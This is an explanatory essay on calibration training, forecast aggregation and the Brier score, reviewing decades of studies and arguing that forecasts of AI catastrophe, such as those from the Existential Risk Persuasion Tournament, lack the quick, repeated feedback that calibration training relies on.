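# Calibration training, aggregation and expert overconfidence about AI risk

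## The claim and the measures needed to test it

Calibration is the match between the probabilities people state and how often they turn out to be right. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims they give an 80% chance come true. Psychologists have measured calibration since at least the 1950s, and most of the people they tested were overconfident. Their probabilities were more extreme than their record justified, or their ranges for an unknown number were too narrow. Calibration training is meant to correct this by having people practice giving probabilities and showing them how often they were right at each level of confidence. Another remedy, aggregation, combines several people's forecasts into one using a mean, a median, a set of weights or a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome.

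Both remedies bear on AI risk, because nobody can read the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI off a table of past cases. Anyone who wants a number has to ask people for their judgement, and then decide how far to trust it. One common line of advice on that decision starts from the psychology of around 1980 and goes like this:

1. Experts are overconfident.
2. Training removes only part of their overconfidence.
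3. Aggregation removes the rest.
4. So forecasts of AI risk need aggregation.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for a reliable aggregate forecast of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. The most rigorous attempt its author could find was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters (people with a top record in earlier forecasting tournaments) made predictions, tried to persuade one another and predicted again. The experts' final estimate was a 3% chance of extinction through AI. The author's estimate was much higher, and stayed there after the author read the results. Even someone who wants an aggregate forecast, then, may not defer to one.

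The fact that training leaves some error is not evidence that aggregation will remove it. If ten people each give a 90% chance to claims of which only 70% come true, their average is also 90%, which is just as overconfident. Averaging helps when people err in different directions, so the argument requires evidence that the errors left after training are of this kind. The conclusion about AI also assumes that what psychologists learned from quiz questions and weather forecasts applies to a technology without precedent.

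### Where the claim comes from

The evidence that people are overconfident is old and plentiful. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges for unknown quantities, such as the population of a country. They were asked to set each range so that the true value had only a 1% chance of being below it and a 1% chance of being above it. If people were well calibrated, the true value would fall outside the range 2% of the time, but it fell outside 20 to 50% of the time.

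In one experiment in the review, a researcher at the RAND Corporation asked 31 people to give ranges for 14 quantities, including the future consumer price index, and supplied past figures with each question. The true values fell outside the participants' ranges 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past figure would always have contained the true value. The participants evidently trusted their own ideas over the data, and anyone who forecasts from trend data could make the same mistake.

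Some experts show little or no overconfidence, and these exceptions matter for the first step. In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, weather forecasters gave ranges for the next day's high temperature that should have missed 25% of the time. The ranges missed 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other. Another study found weather forecasters poorly calibrated, so the profession alone does not explain these results. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, also lists expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as exceptions. All three groups regularly learn how their judgements turned out.

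Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, split 500 general-knowledge questions into an easy half and a hard half. On the easy half, 10 of the 12 untrained participants were underconfident. "Experts are overconfident" is therefore a fair summary for hard questions without feedback, which probably include most questions about AI risk, but it isn't true of experts in general.

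The step from training to aggregation is much harder to trace. Popular accounts of calibration training say that another 1980 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, *Training for calibration*, suggested "corrective technologies" in addition to training. The paper's abstract contains no such suggestion and does not mention markets or averages. It summarises two training experiments in which people improved, but only some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. It ends with a call for research into why the training worked as well as it did, why it did not always carry over, and why some people seemed not to need it. If the phrase appears elsewhere in the paper, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did not count it among their main results.

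The other usual source for the claim is the updated review by Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982), *Calibration of probabilities: The state of the art to 1980*. Its summary, reprinted in *The Psychology of Confidence* (1983), the research firm Perceptronics' final report to the US Navy, supports the second step: "Training can improve calibration only to a limited extent." The same reviewers had already concluded in 1976, from little research, that training improves calibration somewhat. But in the 1982 summary, they do not argue from the limits of training to any conclusion about combining forecasts. They call for more research on how much training people need and with what kind of feedback.

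The 1976 version fits the popular account even less well, because in it Lichtenstein and colleagues considered correcting forecasts from outside and argued against it. This method, recalibration, involves collecting a person's probabilities for questions with known answers, fitting a formula to the errors, and using it to adjust the person's later probabilities. The practical problems were that an expert who suspects that someone is adjusting the numbers may start adjusting them first, and that the test questions have to be as hard as the real ones. They also objected in principle that the corrected numbers need not obey the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of several events must happen, their corrected probabilities may not add up to 100%. They concluded that training was the "more fruitful" approach.

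The closest this research programme comes to corrective methods is *Intuitive Prediction*, a report by two other psychologists, Kahneman and Tversky (1977). It describes a dialogue between one expert and one analyst, without a crowd or a market. The analyst first asks the expert to choose a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and describe how outcomes in that class vary. The expert then makes an intuitive estimate and judges how predictable such outcomes are. Finally, the two move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further when outcomes are less predictable. For example, an editor who loves a manuscript should forecast sales somewhere between those of a bestseller and an ordinary novel. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had tested the procedure systematically.

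Their account of errors in judgement is more directly relevant to aggregation than their proposed remedy. They wrote that these errors are often systematic rather than random and that experts share many of them with laypeople, citing studies of stockbrokers, engineers, intelligence analysts and physicians. Averaging forecasts does not remove a bias that all the forecasters share. Fischhoff's catalogue of remedies for biased judgement, which Perceptronics also printed, lists three options for people whom training cannot improve: replace them, recalibrate their responses, or "plan on error". The catalogue does not include averaging several people's forecasts.

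Later readers kept repeating the claim with little evidence. In the forum question *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, someone reports asking Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who sells such training, for published evidence. Hubbard cited his own book, the Wikipedia article on the subject and the book *Superforecasting*. The questioner found that Hubbard's book relied on a single work from 1980 and that the Wikipedia article cited the book and the same work. The third step may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from the separate research on aggregation.

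### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Testing whether training and aggregation remove the same error requires a measure that separates kinds of error, which calibration alone does not do. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that training might produce forecasters like this, who give up information to look well calibrated. Such forecasters lack discrimination (called "resolution" in some papers), the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Stone and Opel (2000), who trained people with slides of artworks, treat calibration and discrimination as separate abilities.

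The Brier score takes in both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. A person who says 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. In the early 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the average score splits into three parts:

Brier score = c(1 − c) + calibration error − discrimination

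Here c is the share of all claims that are true. The term c(1 − c) depends only on the questions, and no forecaster can change it. For the other two terms, sort the N forecasts into groups by the probability stated. In each group, let n be the number of forecasts, r the stated probability and g the share of claims in the group that are true. Then:

Calibration error = the sum of n(r − g)² over all groups, divided by N

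Discrimination = the sum of n(g − c)² over all groups, divided by N

The calibration error is zero when each stated probability equals the share of claims assigned that probability that came true. Discrimination is large when the groups of claims come true at very different rates, whatever probabilities the forecaster assigned to them.

Suppose four people each give probabilities for the same 200 claims, of which 140 are true, so c is 0.7 and c(1 − c) is 0.21. Ana gives every claim 90%, and Ben gives every claim 70%. Chloe can tell more likely claims from less likely ones. She gives 95% to 100 claims, of which 95 are true, and 45% to the other 100, of which 45 are true. Dev sorts the claims into the same two groups as Chloe but gives them 100% and 70%.

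| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | c(1 − c) | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Chloe | 95% and 45% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1475 |
| Dev | 100% and 70% | 0.21 | 0.0325 | 0.0625 | 0.18 |

The improvement from Ana's 0.25 to Ben's 0.21 comes entirely from calibration. Ben knows no more than Ana about any single claim, but he has the right overall level. The further improvement to Chloe's 0.1475 comes entirely from discrimination, which takes knowledge of the subject. Dev is overconfident and still beats Ben, so a badly calibrated group of experts can be more useful than a well-calibrated group that cannot tell which claims are more likely to be true. Somebody who knows Dev's record can also replace his 100% with 95% and his 70% with 45%, and the corrected forecasts score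 as well as Chloe's. Ben's forecasts cannot be corrected this way because he gives every claim the same number.

The calibration error is squared, so it measures how far off a forecaster's confidence is but not whether it is too high or too low. Anyone who wants to correct the forecaster needs to know both. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran into this problem when they compared 12 untrained people with eight experts on probability judgement (themselves included) who all knew the research on overconfidence. The untrained group was 74% confident on average and got 68% right. The experts were 68% confident and got 75% right, because they had overcorrected for overconfidence. The two groups' calibration errors, 0.0118 and 0.0100, were statistically indistinguishable.

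The other limit is the number of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% where 35% would be right, and 80% where 70% would be right. On a test of 100 questions, this person's chance of looking perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half. Hundreds of questions with known outcomes may be needed before feedback is reliable.

### What "overconfident about AI risk" can mean

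In a quiz with two possible answers, less confidence always means a number closer to 50%, which is what a person who is guessing should say. This doesn't carry over to AI risk, where a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% may be overconfident, and so may a person who puts it at 0.1%. If both respond to advice to be less confident by moving towards 50%, the first becomes less worried and the second more worried. People who call experts "overconfident about AI risk" may be making any of three complaints.

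People who call experts overconfident about AI risk may mean that the experts put the risk too high. In that case the estimate should come down, and the supporting evidence would be a record of similar warnings that came true less often than their stated probabilities implied. Or they may mean that the experts put the risk too low, like people who give a 1% chance to a kind of event that happens 5% of the time, in which case the estimate should go up. Kahneman and Tversky's procedure can produce either result, because it moves an extreme estimate towards the average of a reference class rather than towards 50%. The direction depends on the class chosen. Treating advanced AI as a new technology lowers the estimate, since hardly any technology has killed a large part of humanity, while treating it as an encounter between a species and a more capable competitor raises it. Kahneman and Tversky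 also named forecasts for which little or no relevant class exists, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia.

The remaining complaint is that the experts' ranges are too narrow. We can't infer from this whether the middle of the range is too high or too low. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that some AI capability will arrive in eight to twelve years, but this expert's ranges have missed far more often than one time in ten. The correction is to widen the range, perhaps to between three and thirty years. The middle might hardly move, but the chance of arrival within five years goes up, and so does any danger that depends on an early arrival. Narrow ranges cause larger errors when an estimate has several stages. Lichtenstein and colleagues made this point about a nuclear reactor safety study in which analysts assumed ranges for failure rates at each level of the analysis. If every range is too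 narrow, they argued, the errors compound rather than cancel. An estimate of AI risk that multiplies several uncertain steps has the same weakness.

Once the date has come, a range for a date can be scored by checking whether the date fell inside it. This does not work for a range around a probability, such as "between 1% and 10%", because a catastrophe either happens or does not, and neither outcome falls inside or outside the range.

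The disagreement in the XPT's results reveals little about which complaint is right. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, the experts thought extinction about ten times as likely as the superforecasters did. The experts may have put the risk too high, the superforecasters too low, or both may have erred in the same direction, as many groups did in their forecasts of AI capability up to late 2026. A number halfway between the two groups' estimates would correct both only if the truth lay between them.

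## What calibration training improves and where the gains stop

The claim that training removes only part of people's overconfidence is the best supported of the four steps in the argument for aggregation. Its implications depend on why the improvement stops. If the human mind cannot do any better, someone else has to correct people's forecasts. If people stop improving because their feedback is poor, or because the practice questions differ from the real ones, better feedback and practice questions might help them improve further.

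### A training session

For *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions per session. A question of this kind would be whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants. People picked an answer and wrote down the probability that it was right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

After the session, the researchers group the answers by stated probability and count how many in each group were right. Suppose someone said 100% on 40 questions and got 34 right, and said 70% on 50 others and got 30 right. They were right 85% of the time when certain and 60% of the time when 70% sure, so they should say 100% less often and say 60% where they used to say 70%. The researchers plot these results with the stated probabilities along the bottom and the share of right answers up the side. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on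 the diagonal, and an overconfident person's points lie below it. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also gave each participant measures such as the Brier score and spent five to ten minutes discussing the results before the next 200 questions.

Psychologists use the term "performance feedback" for information about how a person uses numbers to express confidence. It doesn't help anyone answer the questions themselves, such as which of two cities is bigger. Outcome feedback is simpler and just reveals which answers were right.

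The first experiment had 11 training sessions. Participants improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then cut the training to three sessions and saw the same pattern. The training helped modestly with several other probability tasks and not at all with two. The experiments were small, with 24 participants in total. About a third of them, or roughly eight people, already used probabilities well on some tasks before the training began.

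Niu and Harvey (2022) also found an early plateau. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, they asked people to forecast inflation and then told them the actual rate. Participants' overconfidence fell and stayed lower after the feedback stopped, but those who got more feedback did not improve more.

### Lower confidence without better judgement

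Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gives the clearest view of what their trainees had learned. The study tested 15 of these trainees, along with untrained people and experts on probability judgement. Some trainees had done 11 training sessions about a year earlier, and the others had done three sessions three to six months earlier. Everyone answered the same 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates.

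| | Untrained (12) | Trained (15) | Experts (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | +0.057 | −0.029 | −0.068 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers given 100% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Overconfidence here is the average stated probability minus the share of right answers, so a negative number means underconfidence. Sensitivity to difficulty compares the easy half of the questions with the hard half:

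Sensitivity = (average confidence on easy questions − average confidence on hard questions) ÷ (share right on easy questions − share right on hard questions)

A person whose confidence rises exactly as much as their accuracy scores 1. A person who is equally confident on both halves scores 0.

Months after the training ended, the trained group's calibration error was less than half that of the untrained group. The training had lowered people's confidence on easy and hard questions alike, but they were no more accurate than the untrained group and no better at noticing which questions were hard. Across all participants, the share of right answers was about 24 percentage points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones. The trained group's sensitivity of 0.30 corresponds to a rise in confidence of only about 7 points for that 24-point difference, and the untrained group's 0.37 corresponds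 to about 9. The difference between the two groups' sensitivities was not statistically significant.

The trained people were right far more often when they claimed 100% certainty, which could reflect either better judgement or just a stricter standard for claiming certainty. If people rank their answers from least to most certain exactly as before, but say 100% only for the top tenth instead of the top fifth, they will give fewer 100% answers and a larger share of those will be right.

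Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also doubted whether the trained group was better calibrated in general. Because overconfidence depends on difficulty, each group has a level of difficulty at which it is neither over- nor underconfident. They estimated that this level was a test on which the untrained people got about 78% right, the trained people 63% and the experts 58%. The trained group got 67% right on this test, close to its estimated level and to its scores in training. "Perhaps the trained group weren't better," they wrote, and had been lucky with the difficulty of the test. On an easier test, the untrained group might have been better calibrated than the trained group.

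The experts' results are harder to explain. They were clearly more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves scored above the experts' average but admitted they didn't know how they had done it.

### Feedback about confidence and knowledge of the subject

Teaching people about a subject may improve discrimination even if feedback on their confidence doesn't. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared the two kinds of training on the same task. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. After about 45 minutes of training, they did the same with 100 new slides.

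One group of students received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of personal advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities where these weren't justified. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practised on 20 slides. The control group spent the time on an unrelated task. Half of the slides were hard and half were easy, and on the hard ones the scores changed as follows:

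| | Feedback on confidence | Art lecture | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.188 → 0.106 | 0.176 → 0.184 | 0.188 → 0.168 |
| Calibration error | 0.095 → 0.067 | 0.094 → 0.090 | 0.094 → 0.093 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Share right | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Each kind of training improved one component of the Brier score and left the other roughly unchanged. The lecture improved the overall score more, and only the lecture group improved significantly more than the control group on that measure. For people who want accurate forecasts, and not just well-calibrated ones, an hour spent learning about the subject may therefore help more than an hour of calibration training.

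But the lecture also made students more overconfident on the easy slides, from 0.04 to 0.11, even though they got more answers right. The lecturer had presented each period's features as firm rules, and the students probably expected the rules to work nearly every time. Stone and Opel thought this a reasonable mistake, since the students knew they had learned something but couldn't tell how much. Experts who keep learning about their field but never score their forecasts are in much the same position.

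The students who received feedback on their confidence improved mostly by avoiding extreme numbers. In the other two groups, 0% and 100% were the most common answers. The feedback group rarely gave them and kept most of its answers between 30% and 70%. On the easy slides the group overcorrected slightly, going from 0.04 overconfident to 0.02 underconfident.

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, tested whether people learn to discriminate better when shown their discrimination scores. Participants made 55 forecasts of football game outcomes in each of four sessions. According to Stone and Opel's account, feedback on calibration improved calibration, mostly by reducing overconfidence, while feedback on discrimination improved nothing. This makes sense, because learning that you are bad at telling winners from losers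 doesn't show you how to do it better.

### Intelligence analysts

Students answering quiz questions may not be much like experts whose job is to make forecasts. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) reports a test of a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course, from Hubbard's firm, takes three to four hours online. It consists of quizzes with feedback and teaches two techniques for adjusting an answer.

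The main technique is a choice between two imaginary bets. Someone who says they are 80% sure of an answer can either win $1,000 if the answer is right or spin a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If they prefer the wheel, they are less than 80% sure and should lower the number until they have no preference. If they prefer to bet on the answer, they should raise the number. The other technique is to assume that the answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.

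Before and after the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger. They also gave 20 ranges for city populations, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. At the start they were overconfident on the ranges and, to the researchers' surprise, underconfident on the true-or-false statements. The course made their ranges much better, but their confidence on the true-or-false statements, already too low, fell further.

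The average bias (confidence minus accuracy) across the two tasks fell from 0.21 to 0.01, but it ended near zero because overconfidence on one task cancelled underconfidence on the other. The analysts were still clearly overconfident on the task where the course had helped, which asked for 90% ranges. The averages in the paper imply that these ranges contained the true figure less than half the time before the course, and only about two thirds to three quarters of the time after it.

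Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident, but no better at judging how confident they should be. Improvements on the ranges and on the statements were uncorrelated, although analysts who had gained a general skill should have improved on both. Part of the result may be explained by the course's content, since it spends much more time on overconfidence than on underconfidence, and thinking of reasons you might be wrong is unlikely to make you more confident. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of taking the test twice. Most analysts took the second test within a few days of finishing the course, so the study also can't show how long the change lasts.

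Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which also found them underconfident. A course that lowers everyone's confidence would have made those forecasts worse.

### Forecasting tournaments

The largest trials took place in forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to receive training. The volunteers forecast real events, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear device before a given date.

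*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost half a million forecasts made by 2,860 people over three years. Among people who worked alone, those without training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, and those who had taken one hour of online training by 2.0 points. About 1.4 points of the improvement came from lower confidence and 0.8 from being right more often. The benefit did not fade over each tournament year, which lasted about nine months, but Moore and colleagues suspected that the regular scores all forecasters received helped to preserve it.

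Two points of overconfidence is very little, and even the untrained forecasters did better than people in most earlier research, where the average was about nine points. But forecasters were much more overconfident when they claimed to be certain. When they said they were 95% sure, they were right 90% of the time, but when they said 100%, they were right only 84% of the time. The same drop appeared in the groups that had an hour of training. On a yes-or-no question, giving one outcome 100% means giving the other 0%, so about one in six of the events that these forecasters had ruled out happened anyway. This matters for anyone judging how much weight to put on very small probabilities.

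*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measured how the same training programme affected accuracy. In the first year, two versions of the training improved Brier scores by 10% and 11% compared with untrained forecasters. The improvement was 12% in the second year, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth, although the abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%. The analysis included only people who forecast on more than 30 questions in a year, so the result applies to volunteers who kept going.

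The course taught much more than how to use probabilities, so not all of this should be credited to calibration training. It told people to start from a reference class of similar past cases, as Kahneman and Tversky had advised, and covered averaging independent estimates, using statistical models and updating on new evidence. Chang and colleagues report that it improved discrimination as well as calibration, which feedback on confidence alone had not done for the students in the earlier experiments.

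In the final year, trained forecasters marked which of the course's principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Those who said they had compared the event with similar cases made the most accurate forecasts. The principles from the political part of the course, such as knowing the main players and what they want, showed no such benefit. These are correlations, and the people who looked up similar cases may have been better forecasters anyway. Still, the results suggest that much of the gain came from a method for finding relevant information.

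Experience by itself did little to improve forecasts. In the second year, untrained veterans of the tournament scored the same as untrained newcomers, and in the third year they scored 9% worse. Moore and colleagues also found that forecasters in their third year were no better calibrated than those in their first. Forecasters who updated each question more often were more accurate, but people who care more about a question probably both update more often and forecast more accurately.

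### Smaller trials since 2023

Further trials of feedback on its own have had mixed results. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the app slightly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. Since the training was generic and the forecasts were about football, this is some evidence that the skill carries over to new subjects. The researchers called it a proof of concept because the effect was modest and nobody had reported a similar one before.

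Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, found no benefit from feedback. One group in their experiment saw a score after every answer and learned at the end of each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident. Despite such direct feedback, this group did not become better calibrated, and neither did the group given simpler feedback. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, roughly a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, were better calibrated throughout but did not improve more than the others.

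Feedback may reduce overconfidence only when it surprises people. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which participants first answered five questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others stayed overconfident. In a separate vocabulary experiment, learning which answers were right made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing well.

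### Who is well calibrated already

Kelly and Mandel list weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors among the well-calibrated groups, and all three get quick feedback. Weather forecasters get thousands of chances to compare a stated probability of rain with what happened the next day. Stone and Opel add that training in meteorology includes calibration, whereas most programmes in medicine and clinical psychology teach the signs of each illness but little about how to turn those signs into probabilities. Experts in those two fields often do poorly on calibration tests.

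These groups are not a controlled experiment, so their good calibration may not come from prompt feedback. Bettors who misjudge the odds lose money and may give up, so those who remain for psychologists to study could have been well calibrated from the start. The groups' tasks are also unusually repetitive. Someone who has forecast rain for 20 years has in effect practised on one question, and this evidence doesn't show that they would be well calibrated on questions about elections.

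Results from the IARPA tournaments partly address that second worry, since the volunteers forecast questions ranging from papal elections to nuclear tests. Moore and colleagues compared them with a famously well-calibrated group of meteorologists, whose next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13. The volunteers averaged 0.14 in the last week before each question closed. The comparison slightly favors the volunteers, because the answers to many political questions are almost known by then. But they were also well calibrated earlier on, except in their most extreme forecasts.

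Selection may also play a part. The volunteers were unusually educated and motivated, and they were already well calibrated at the start, so the feedback during the tournament can't be the whole explanation. Moore and colleagues said their results gave few clues about why the volunteers did so well.

### A limit of the mind or a limit of the feedback

The early plateau fits two explanations: the mind may be able to improve only so far, or feedback may have little left to teach after the first session. Ten further sessions added almost nothing in a 1980 study, and neither more data on inflation nor extra years in a tournament helped. But feedback on confidence mostly teaches people how far their confidence is above or below their accuracy, and someone who has learned that they are eight points too confident has little to gain from hearing it again. Even a perfect student would therefore stop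 improving after the first session.

The insensitivity to difficulty is better evidence for a mental limit, since even experts who knew the problem well scored only 0.60, where 1 is ideal. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought that to score higher, people might have to decide how confident they are, separately judge how hard the question is, and then adjust their confidence. This is an unnatural way to think, because most of us judge how hard a question is by how unsure we feel about it.

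But part of this limit comes from a lack of knowledge. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person answers 100 questions about which of two cities has more people, says 70% on each, and gets 70 right. A researcher who knows the populations then splits the questions into 50 pairs that are close in size and 50 that are far apart. The person got 30 of the close pairs right (60%) and 40 of the others (80%), so they look overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones. They could have avoided this only by knowing which pairs were close, which takes knowledge of cities. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured difficulty in much the same way, so no amount of feedback about confidence could have brought their participants to a score of 1.

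People who are well calibrated are the main evidence against a fixed mental limit. If about a third of ordinary participants used probabilities well on some tasks before any training, and thousands of volunteers could forecast world politics with an average overconfidence of two to four points, then the human mind can be well calibrated on at least some hard questions. Martin and Mandel's result suggests that people differ in ways that persist despite feedback. This would be a reason to choose forecasters carefully, but it doesn't show that everyone has the same limit.

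The evidence that training fails to transfer is stronger. The 1980 training did not help with two of the other tasks, and the Canadian analysts' gains on one kind of question were unrelated to their gains on another, even though both were about city populations. Glenberg, Sanocki and Epstein, in *Enhancing Calibration*, studied how well people judge what they have learned from reading. A practice test improved these judgements only when it drew on nearly the same knowledge and thinking as the final test. The person who asked *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?* made a similar complaint about the evidence other forum users offered, which showed people practising on trivia and then doing better on trivia. The football study and the tournaments are evidence that training does transfer, but the gain in the football study was small, and the tournament forecasters kept receiving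 scores on the real questions.

Theory also suggests that feedback on the real questions matters most. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be well calibrated. Those who don't learn the outcomes can expect this only under the strong condition that they see the events as independent of one another.

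So the ceiling that psychologists found around 1980 mostly reflects limits on feedback and transfer, along with gaps in knowledge that calibration training could not fill. Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, as Moore and colleagues summarise it, shows how much these limits can matter outside the laboratory. Forecasters were about 3 points overconfident on short-term questions outside their own field, while experts making long-term forecasts within their field were more than 20 points overconfident. The experts knew more about the subject, but they had to wait years to find out whether they were right.

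## Why forecasts of AI catastrophe lack the feedback that training needs

Unlike Tetlock's political experts, people who forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 may never find out whether they were right. XPT participants estimated the probability of such a catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within a five-year period. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported median forecasts of 12% among the AI experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters.

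Calibration training relies on many similar questions that resolve quickly and whose outcomes don't all depend on the same cause. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, add that the feedback should be unambiguous and that people need clear incentives to be candid about their uncertainty. Forecasts of the next day's rain come close to meeting these conditions, but forecasts of AI catastrophe do not.

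The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century will be answered only once. If we could watch 50 independent versions of the century, the experts' figure would lead us to expect catastrophes in six of them and the superforecasters' figure in one, and we could start to tell which group was closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the same problem for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting when it will.

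Feedback on these forecasts will also be slow unless a catastrophe happens soon, and then it would come too late to be useful as practice. The outcome may not even be clear. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, forecasters could disagree about whether AI had caused the deaths.

Feedback also helps only if there is something stable to learn. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), argue that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Weather follows much the same rules from year to year, but AI systems keep changing, so what forecasters learn from harm done by today's systems may not apply to much more capable ones.

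### How little a quiet decade shows

Each year without a catastrophe is a small piece of feedback, and one might hope that these pieces add up. Suppose the yearly risk is constant from 2022 to 2100, a period of 78 years. If p is the chance of a catastrophe in the whole period, then:

Chance of ten quiet years = (1 − p)^(10/78)

The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is about 98.4% under the experts' 12% forecast and 99.7% under the superforecasters' 2.13%. Such a decade is only about 1.4% more likely if the superforecasters are right. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally plausible should give the superforecasters' view a 50.3% chance after a decade without a catastrophe.

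The real forecasts make the early years even less informative, because both groups thought that most of the danger would come later. Their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply the following:

| No catastrophe by | Chance according to experts | Chance according to superforecasters | Shift in the odds towards superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 99.65% | 99.99% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 95% | 99.27% | 4.5% |
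| 2100 | 88% | 97.87% | 11% |

Even if the whole century passes without a catastrophe, someone who started out 50% confident that the superforecasters were right, rather than the experts, should become only about 53% confident. A catastrophe by 2030 would be much stronger evidence. It would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by 35, because they thought it 35 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

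Years without a catastrophe count against people who expect one soon. Someone who gives a 95% chance of catastrophe by 2100, at a constant yearly risk, is giving only a 68% chance that the first ten years pass without one. If they gave 95% for the next ten years alone, that chance would be just 5%, and a quiet decade would be strong evidence against their forecast. But the typical expert and the typical superforecaster in the XPT disagreed about a risk that both considered small in any one decade, so waiting does little to settle their disagreement.

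### When forecasters can expect to be calibrated

The need for independent outcomes is less obvious than the need for quick ones. It comes from mathematical results that Kadane and Lichtenstein reviewed about coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the rules of probability.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proved that Bayesian forecasters should expect to be well calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. For example, someone who forecasts the chance of rain every evening knows what happened on every earlier day. If it has rained on half of the days given a 30% chance, the forecaster can see that and will already have allowed for it in tonight's forecast. Let Y be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be tonight's forecast. Given everything the forecaster knows tonight, the expected value of Y − p is zero. The same is true every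 evening, whatever happened before, so the forecaster expects the errors to cancel out in the long run, even if rainy days come in long spells.

Dawid's proof shows what coherent forecasters must believe about their own calibration, and that belief may be wrong. They must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far, which is more certainty than any sensible person would have. Dawid himself found this implication awkward.

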